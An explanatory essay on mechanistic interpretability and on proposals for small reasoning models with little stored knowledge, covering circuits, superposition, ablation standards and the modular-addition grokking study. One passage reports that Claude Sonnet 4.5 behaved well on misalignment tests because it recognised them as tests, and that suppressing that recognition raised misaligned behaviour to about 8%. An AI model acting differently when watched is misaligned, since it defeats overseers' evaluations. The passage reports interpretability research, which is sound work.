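# Explaining a model's weights by its mechanisms, and whether small models that reason with little knowledge would help

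## Weights, mechanisms and what counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Developers design this procedure, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out.

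One proposal for making a model's weights easier to explain is to build minimal reasoning models. These are small models meant to reason well while storing few facts about the world, which would leave less to explain. Judging this proposal requires some idea of what an explanation of a network's weights would look like, and how to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds right.

### How a transformer computes

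Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the input. Each position in the text then has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. The numbers in the residual stream are activations, as are all the other numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change from input to input.

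A layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each reads the stream and adds its result back. If h is the stream as the layer receives it, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original embeddings and everything the components added to it, so a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

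Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into fractions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and writes the mixture into the stream at the current position. Several heads do this in parallel in each layer.

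An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, negative sums become zero and positive ones stay as they are). The neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by the result and adds it to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

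### Why the numbers alone explain nothing

The full list of a model's weights is in one sense a perfect description of it, since anyone who has the list can compute any output, but the list is useful for little else. A weight of 0.3 between the 17th number in the residual stream and the 402nd neuron has no meaning until one knows what that number and that neuron represent, which depends on many other weights. The individual values are also partly arbitrary. No operation in the residual stream depends on the choice of coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, changing nearly every weight without changing any output. Most models are also dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in a dense model connects to thousands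 of others, and most neurons seem to perform many functions at once.

A description of a mechanism looks quite different. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs can predict that C comes next in the sequence A B C A B. As Barez and colleagues recount it, a head in the first layer writes at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark and copies its token, C, to the output. One sentence can describe the whole mechanism: find the last time this token appeared and predict whatever followed it. Removing heads of the second kind, called induction heads, damages the model's ability to pick up patterns from its context, as one would expect from this account.

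### From weights to a description

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. When a test fails, the researcher changes either the descriptions or the decomposition.

Decomposing the network into parts causes the most trouble. Many neurons are active for several unrelated things, so researchers now prefer to describe networks in terms of features rather than neurons and attention heads, which early work treated as the natural parts. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". It may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a particular combination of many activations. The leading explanation for why features often don't match individual neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features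 than it has neurons.

A case with three features and two neurons shows how this can work. Let the activations of the two neurons be the coordinates of a point in a plane, and give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−½, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature 1 is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). To read off a feature, later layers multiply the activations by that feature's direction and add up the products, which gives 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. So two neurons can represent three features without error, as long as only one is present at a time. With features 1 and 2 both present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and the readings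 are all zero. The scheme works well when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide, which is plausible for most of the things a text can be about. But it makes the weights harder to interpret, because the first neuron helps represent all three features and any weight attached to it affects all three.

In 2023, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* described superposition as the obstacle his team was trying to overcome first. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons learned to respond to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

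A circuit is a set of network parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. The two heads in the A B C example form a circuit. The parts may be whole layers, heads, neurons or features, depending on how finely the researcher has divided the network.

Some researchers start with a concept and look for it in the network. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to see whether the information is present there. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that point, but not that the model uses it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* that the probe itself may have picked up a spurious correlation.

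Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. The most common intervention is ablation, in which they remove a part of the model, or hold it at an average value, and see what changes. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one input into the model's computation on another. If replacing one part's activations on "Paris" with those from "Rome" makes the model answer "Italy", that part carried information about the city.

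### Four standards

Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what a finished explanation is. Palumbo and colleagues complained in 2024 that there was no common standard for judging an analyst's claim, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still finds no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers all want faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. In practice, they hold explanations to one of four standards, some much harder to meet than others.

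The weakest kind of explanation is a plausible story. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature, or at what an attention head attends to, and writes a description that fits. Such stories are indispensable as hypotheses, but they make poor conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that automatic methods for describing features can score well even on random structure. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might be driving both the activations and the refusal.

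A stricter standard asks for a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient under ablation. Barez and colleagues give the two scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the full model

Testing a mechanism requires measuring both its sufficiency and its necessity. Suppose a model contains two independent copies of a mechanism, and either can do the job alone. Each copy is fully sufficient, but its necessity is zero because removing it leaves the other to do the job. Something similar happens in real models, where later parts often compensate for a missing earlier one. This effect is called self-repair.

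The scores also depend on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated activations. Averages over the task's own prompts preserve whatever those prompts have in common, so the ablated parts still contribute. Averages over the whole training corpus are a stricter test, but a circuit that passes has still been shown to work only on the prompts tried. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues accept that an intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested, but deny that this identifies *the* refusal mechanism or shows that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model.

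A third standard is correct prediction on new inputs. Palumbo and colleagues worked out a demanding version for a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. They explain it as a short program, with the first layer parsing the formula into clauses and the second trying out assignments of true and false to the variables. Besides the right final answer, they require each step of the program to match the corresponding stage of the network, both alone and in sequence, so that small errors can't build up unnoticed. Replacing a stage of the network with the matching step of the program must also leave the output unchanged. These conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over randomly drawn inputs, and one can estimate ε by sampling. The weakness is the sampling, since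 a few thousand random formulas will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million.

The most exacting standard is to derive a model's accuracy from its weights and a description of the possible inputs, without running the model to measure it. For a tiny network, trying every input would also give the accuracy but would explain nothing, so a derivation is useful only if it is much shorter than that exhaustive check. This standard makes gaps in an explanation hard to hide, because an argument that overlooks part of the mechanism will generally give a figure that is looser or further from the true accuracy than necessary.

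None of the four criteria measures how much of a model an explanation covers. An account of how a network closes quotation marks might meet all four and still leave the rest of the network unexplained.

### The ambitious and the pragmatic view

In 2025 researchers openly disagreed about how ambitious mechanistic interpretability should be. In March Google DeepMind researchers said they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, then their main tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition by rewriting activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In April Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, discussed both events and argued that years of effort had yielded no real insight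 into how AI systems behave.

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored an unexpected 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough for this purpose.

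Disappointment also played a part. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but couldn't say what a given error meant. When it turned to practical tasks, it got answers faster, and several were unwelcome. For instance, classifiers built on the extracted features mostly failed to generalise better than ordinary probes. The team lists superposition across layers, self-repair and the long tool-using runs of current models among the reasons full reverse engineering still looks far off. It sees some progress on models that are interpretable by construction, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the largest systems. Robert Wiblin's interview with Nanda includes a blunter assessment, that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

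Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that some hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is scheming, are hard to tell apart from outside. Understanding the mechanism, he adds, would also show why a safety method works, which would give some warning before it stops working on future systems built differently. Gao disagrees that full understanding is too vague a goal to measure. He says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, but that slightly weaker tests leave plenty of room to measure improvement. OpenAI makes a related argument for its own research. It says that explanations at the most granular level rest on fewer assumptions, but concedes that they are still far from explaining complex behaviour.

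Goodfire, in *on optimism for interpretability*, also believes that people can build frontier systems they understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we made, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. This is a fair point about access, since researchers can run any experiment on a network and many experiments take little effort. But easier access doesn't shorten the final description of the network.

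The pragmatic programme also has critics. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that work on a model's internals now has to beat methods that ignore them, so the work that survives is whatever improved the metric, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Joshi and colleagues are milder. They value success on a stand-in task, but argue that one needs a causal account to say when it should carry over to other conditions. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the pragmatic manifesto, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and another replies that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

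The ambitious and pragmatic camps are closer on evidence than their names suggest. Nanda's team accepts making a falsifiable prediction about a model as a good task, and Gao wants numerical scores. They disagree about whether a more faithful explanation is worth the effort before it has proved useful, and whether a complete one is possible at all. The strongest argument that it isn't possible comes from a commenter on Gao's essay, who says that the world is very detailed, AI systems take in much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it. The commenter also asks how the ambitious approach would still differ from the pragmatic one if it settled for good approximate arguments. Another reader suggests going back to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers and then four. The objection about detail is strongest for models that have absorbed a large part of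 the internet. How much it applies to a small model that stores few facts depends on how complicated the model's reasoning turns out to be.

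## The proposal for small models that reason but know little

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the idea of a minimal reasoning model its best-known name, the "cognitive core". He sketched an early version in July 2024, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. Karpathy compared this to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary internet passages from their first few words. The text contains demonstrations of thinking, but they are "entangled" with knowledge. He thought people would need large models to help rewrite the training data in a better form, so he expected models to grow before they could shrink. Each generation would prepare data for the next, until even GPT-2, a small model from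 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on the result.

In a post of 27 June 2025, which Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* covered, Karpathy described a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. It would run all the time at the centre of a personal computer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he said pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills the model with knowledge, and it builds the small circuits and algorithms that make the model intelligent. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects is holding models back. A language model can repeat a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. Karpathy thinks people benefit from having poor memories because it forces them to look for general patterns.

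Karpathy's best example came from writing nanochat, a small chatbot project in which he used his own routine to synchronize eight processors during training. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component, which he had deliberately left out. He blamed their memory of how such code usually looks, but they may instead have failed to understand unusual code. This is also one programmer's experience with models that have since been surpassed.

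Karpathy guessed that a cognitive core might need about a billion parameters, when the largest models had around a trillion. He thinks models are so big because their pretraining data, taken from the internet, is mostly junk, and compressing it is mainly "memory work". A core would probably learn through distillation, in which a small model is trained to match the output of a larger one. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a core shouldn't shrink to tens of millions of parameters or fewer, Karpathy could offer only a feeling that anything interesting should take a billion. He also conceded that the core would need some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. Yao Fu has separately hypothesised that under 10 billion active parameters would be enough for most reasoning within human knowledge, but admits he lacks concrete evidence.

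### Handing the model its facts

Much of the appeal is that such models would be cheap to run. Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, asks why answering a question about someone's inbox should involve multiplying by the weights that store the order of the kings of England. Where background knowledge is useful, a short summary from a search would provide it far more cheaply. A model small enough for a phone could run almost for free. Goedecke notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had mentioned the idea as a company goal before Karpathy's 2025 post. Altman's ideal model was small and fast, with superhuman reasoning, a trillion-token context and access to a vast number of tools.

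Facts in the prompt may also be easier for a model to use than facts in its weights. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 1.1 trillion bits of weights at 16 bits per parameter. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of weights per training token. When the same model processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of attention keys and values per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and most of the 320 kilobytes can't be new information about the text. But the comparison fits Karpathy's description of knowledge in the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the prompt as working memory. He finds that a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

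Some supporters of such models also see a safety benefit. If a model depends on outside sources for its facts, people can read what it has received and get some idea of what it is drawing on. People can already read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, but it may be an incomplete or misleading account of the computation. Requests for facts would be harder to fake, because the model needs the facts to do the task. Supporters expect this to help more with control, which means preventing harm from an AI system that may have bad aims, than with giving the system good aims. However, as with a successful probe, the record wouldn't show how the model used the information, and it would leave out any basic knowledge still in the model's weights.

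### Training reasoning apart from knowledge

Han, Pari and colleagues at MIT and Harvard present the most developed version of the proposal in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025). They argue that current models reason poorly in unfamiliar settings because their training ties reasoning to knowledge. A model trained on sums such as 5+3=8 and 2+1=3 can reduce its prediction errors by learning which symbols tend to follow which, without learning to add.

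To test how well reasoning transfers, they gave six models simple programming tasks in two obscure languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. The prompts contained the language's full rules and worked examples. Most of the models did badly, though the tasks would have been easy in a common language such as Python.

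| Task | Best result among the other five models | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print a two-letter word (10 examples) | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 9% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five elements | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (10 examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o1 was the only one of the six models with extensive training in reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. Han and colleagues take o1's lead over the other five as a sign that such training helps. But o1 also had ordinary pretraining, so absorbing a lot of knowledge didn't stop it from learning to handle some of the unfamiliar tasks. The experiment didn't compare models with more and less knowledge, so it can't show that knowledge caused the failures. A Brainf\*\*k program must raise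 a memory cell to 104 to print the letter h, so a model may understand the language and still miscount. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger.

Han and colleagues propose three changes, starting with the training objective. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the probability of each token x_t given the tokens before it:

maximise Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ)

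They would instead train from the start on rewards r_t for the model's own attempts:

maximise the expected value of Σ r_t

Han and colleagues cite Go as a precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before improving through reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero surpassed it without human games. Because the two systems also differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. The agent trained only on rewards won every game against one trained only to imitate the top 100 players. When the imitator also received reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from its original play, the reward-only agent won 66% of games under a mild penalty and 92% under a stricter one. Developers usually train language models with a similar penalty, because without one the models can drift into gibberish that earns rewards. Han and colleagues accept that without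 the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could play equally well.

Their experiment with a language model was further from the proposal. They trained an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick out vectors at right angles to a given vector. It started with 89% accuracy on test questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. Training on questions with answers before reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%, despite perfect accuracy on the training questions. This version had learned to give answers directly without working through the steps. The result is evidence against one way of teaching a task, but both versions started from the same pretrained model, with all its knowledge.

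Nobody can yet do the full experiment, because a model with random weights and a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would almost never produce correct reasoning by chance, so there would be almost nothing to reward. The second change is therefore to start with artificial tasks, such as logic games with randomly generated rules and only a few symbols, and make them gradually harder. To move to natural language, one could keep the middle layers, where Han and colleagues expect the general reasoning to be, and adapt the layers that handle input and output. They admit that reasoning learned on badly chosen tasks might not transfer.

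The last change would put knowledge in an external memory. The reasoning network would see only a short window of text and learn through reinforcement learning what to read from the memory and what to write to it. Ordinary retrieval systems tend to find passages by a fixed rule and add them all to a long prompt. Han and colleagues hope that a short window will leave the model fewer accidental correlations to exploit.

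### The argument from ease of explanation

Karpathy, Goedecke, and Han and colleagues argue mainly from cost and generalisation. Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research came closer to arguing from ease of understanding. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that the short length and limited vocabulary of children's stories would make small language models easier to train and understand. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li* describes how he and Li created TinyStories, a collection of such stories, and trained models with between 1 million and 33 million parameters on it. But Eldan wasn't trying to remove knowledge from a reasoning model, and even a children's story requires some facts about the world.

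No one seems to have published the full argument that minimal reasoning models would be easier to reverse engineer. A reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Stored facts take up much of a model's capacity.
2. Stored facts make the model's circuits harder to read.
3. A model can learn to reason without those facts.
4. What a small model learns resembles what large models do.

If all four are true, researchers could work out how a minimal model reasons and use the result as a guide to larger ones. Resemblance to large models would matter much less if people used the minimal model itself, because researchers would then need to explain only that model. Goedecke doubts that people would use it. He recalls people saying that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would be transformative if it could run on a phone. Small models have since surpassed GPT-3.5, but he still considers them mostly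 toys because people get better results from current large models.

### How much of the difficulty comes from facts

The evidence that facts take up most of a model is indirect. Larger models recall more facts, and small ones can be surprisingly capable. Goedecke points out that GPT-3, with probably 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, while one of Google's Gemma models later scored about 65% with roughly a fifty-eighth as many parameters. But MMLU tests both knowledge and reasoning, and training methods had improved by then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-3 was devoted to each.

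Researchers could get better evidence by training models of several sizes in the same way and testing them separately on recalling facts and on reasoning about facts in the prompt. If recall kept improving with size after reasoning had levelled off, that would suggest the extra parameters mostly store facts. How small a reasoning model could be depends on the share of parameters that store facts. Going from a trillion parameters to Karpathy's billion would mean doing without 99.9% of them. If facts took up 90%, a model without them would still have 100 billion parameters.

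The space that facts take up is also a poor measure of how hard they are to explain. If a network retrieved a million facts by the same mechanism, a complete account of it would need a very long table of facts but perhaps only one explanation of how they are retrieved. Removing the facts would shorten the table, but it would make the network's reasoning easier to explain only if the facts had been interfering with it.

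Superposition is a plausible way for this to happen. In the earlier example of three features sharing two neurons, removing one feature would let each of the others have its own neuron. But a minimal reasoning model would have fewer neurons as well as fewer features, and a network that lost half of each would be just as crowded. Even if there were room to spare, training might fill it with other useful features or leave the neurons shared. A fair test would compare two models of the same size and reasoning ability, one trained with many facts and the other with few. If facts are the problem, the second should have smaller circuits that pass the same tests of necessity and sufficiency. OpenAI's sparse models restrict a network's connections, instead of its knowledge, to make its circuits simpler.

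### Whether reasoning depends on what a model knows

Studies of how models acquire reasoning give the proposal some encouragement. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, found that very small changes to an ordinary model's weights could produce most of the new capabilities of a reasoning model. A rank-1 change replaces a matrix of weights W with

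W′ = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers, and each entry of b aᵀ is the product of one number from each list. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this takes 10,000 new numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. Many of the changes were also interpretable.

But Ward and colleagues made these changes to a large model that already knew a great deal, so the small change may only have made the model use abilities it already had. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) supports this reading. It concludes that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, mainly makes a model more likely to produce correct answers that it could already produce. Neither study shows which parts of the original model the reasoning depends on, or whether the model could still reason without the facts. Experiments that remove facts, or withhold them during training, test this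 more directly.

Goedecke suspects that reasoning and knowledge will be hard to separate. People learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples and apply them more generally only after a lot of practice. If a language model's reasoning still depends on the examples it learned from, removing its knowledge of them would remove the method too. Karpathy's basic curriculum partly answers this concern, since it could include the examples a model needs. But nobody knows how many that would be, and if a small model needs most of what a large model knows, little could be removed.

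Han and colleagues discuss a related objection, that no one can draw a clear line between knowledge and reasoning. Suppose a model reads that some coffee was unbearably hot and has to say what a man poured it into. It may choose a porcelain cup over a metal one because it has seen that phrase often, or because it has worked out that metal would burn his hand. They reply that knowledge and reasoning can be combined for efficiency, since someone who repeats the same reasoning often enough will do better to remember the result, but they want a system that can separate the two when it encounters something new. This seems right about how a trained model should behave, but it doesn't answer Goedecke's worry about what a model needs in order to learn to reason at all.

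Goedecke also cites research at Anthropic suggesting that larger models have better abstractions. A question about dogs might activate only a "dog" feature in a small model, but also "animal" or "pet" features in a large one. If good reasoning needs broad abstractions and these need many parameters, a small model can't reason well however little it has memorised. A defender could reply that ordinary small models use some of their limited capacity to store facts, so a model that didn't have to store them might have room for better abstractions. One could test this by looking for the broader features in two small models of equal size, one trained with the facts and one without.

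### What toy language models show about large ones

Induction heads are the best evidence that small models resemble large ones. Researchers first discovered them in a two-layer model, then found them in every language model they examined. In larger models they seem to contribute to more complex behaviour, such as translation and learning from examples in a prompt. Their discovery also helped researchers understand how a larger model identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Toy models are also useful for developing methods, even when their circuits don't recur in larger models. Work on them led researchers to treat the residual stream as the central object in a transformer, but some techniques that worked well on toy models have been less useful on real ones.

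TinyStories models are more like ordinary language models, since they write English, but they may not do much reasoning. A version with one layer and 21 million parameters writes grammatical sentences that don't form a coherent story. In one sample, a girl goes for a walk, decides she wants a ride and is suddenly flying through the sky. A two-layer model does better. In its story, a bear asks a bird to explore a mountain with him, and most of what follows makes sense, although the bird's first reply has no effect on what happens.

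Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they would learn from explaining such a model completely. Sceptics think the one-layer model has mostly memorised which words follow particular pairs and triples of words, and does nothing that requires a step of reasoning. If so, a full explanation would be a collection of shallow heuristics that reveals little about GPT-4. Others reply that GPT-4 and the human mind may also be collections of heuristics. They would like to turn a TinyStories model into ordinary program code, probably with many lookup tables, and see whether the program is any simpler than the network. One suggestion is to start with three or four layers, so that there is at least one layer between the first and the last and small circuits have room to form.

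The reply about GPT-4 supports the resemblance between small and large models but somewhat weakens the case for the proposal. If reasoning in large models is a huge collection of special cases, a small model may work the same way, but removing its facts won't leave a short algorithm for researchers to find. A model that has learned only a few of those special cases would be easier to explain because it can do less.

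The record of interpretability methods is also discouraging. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, recounts how techniques that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and how different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might also be active on vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. The failures on real models show only that the methods didn't transfer, and the mechanisms might still be the same in both. To find out, researchers would have to identify a reasoning circuit in a small model, predict where its counterpart is in a large one and what ablating it would do, and then test those predictions.

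## Modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They then worked out the algorithm it uses. This is one of the most complete accounts of a transformer's weights, and the network contains no facts about the world. More than two years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal.

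The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. The sizes of its matrices imply a total of about 227,000 weights. The input is three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own embedding, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

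The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalisation in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. If each number a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2π/113, then adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum that passes 113 simply goes around again. The numbers can also be placed k steps apart instead of one, which gives the angle w_k = 2πk/113 per unit. The value of k is called the frequency. The network uses several frequencies at once, and for each it does the following:

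1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w_k(a+b). Writing θ for w_k a and φ for w_k b, the identities are:

   cos(θ+φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

   sin(θ+φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

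   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)

The third step needs no further multiplication of activations, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the weights can store. The network then adds up the results, with a fixed strength α_k for each frequency:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens at every frequency when c is the remainder of a+b, so the right answer gets the highest score.

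Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each unit is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
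|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but the answer's neighbours on the circle score almost as high, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also explains. With 113 numbers on the circle, the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, and slight noise could make the model pick the wrong answer. Each frequency puts different numbers next to the right answer, so adding the scores from several frequencies leaves only the right answer with a high score.

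### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the weights by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had a substantial presence, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They also multiplied together the matrices that lead from the neurons to the scores, which gave a single matrix with almost 58,000 entries. They could rebuild this matrix from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

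Along each of those ten directions, the MLP neurons' activations closely follow the cosine or sine of w_k(a+b), which accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variation. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two products in the identity have coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values the identity requires. Most neurons also specialise in a single frequency. A formula using only that frequency explains at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons.

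Ablation showed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, while removing only those ten made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the 433 specialised neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

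This is strong evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. It also avoids the sampling problem in the 2-SAT study by Palumbo and colleagues, because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs. But the simplified network is not quite equivalent to the original. It performs better, because the original contains some leftover computation that slightly harms it. Nanda and colleagues also did not meet the most demanding of the four standards, which is to derive the accuracy from the weights.

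The second step is the least certain part of the account. The products of cosines and sines appear in the MLP's output, but it is hard to tell which operations compute them. Kantamneni and Tegmark later wrote in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that neither they nor Nanda had managed to isolate this computation.

### Why the jump came late

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the algorithm through training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies in its scores, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the algorithm, even on pairs it had memorised, while its test results barely changed. Its test results jumped during the next 4,600 passes, as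 the memorised answers disappeared and stopped interfering.

The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero during training. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than a memorised table needs, so weight decay favours it. The networks in the 2023 study never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, and the delay vanished when they had enough training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise.

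This fits Karpathy's idea that a poor memory forces a learner to find general patterns. But pressure against memorising can replace facts with an algorithm only where an algorithm exists. A network can drop a memorised sum because it can compute the same answer with a rule, but it can't work out the capital of France that way.

### Clock and Pizza

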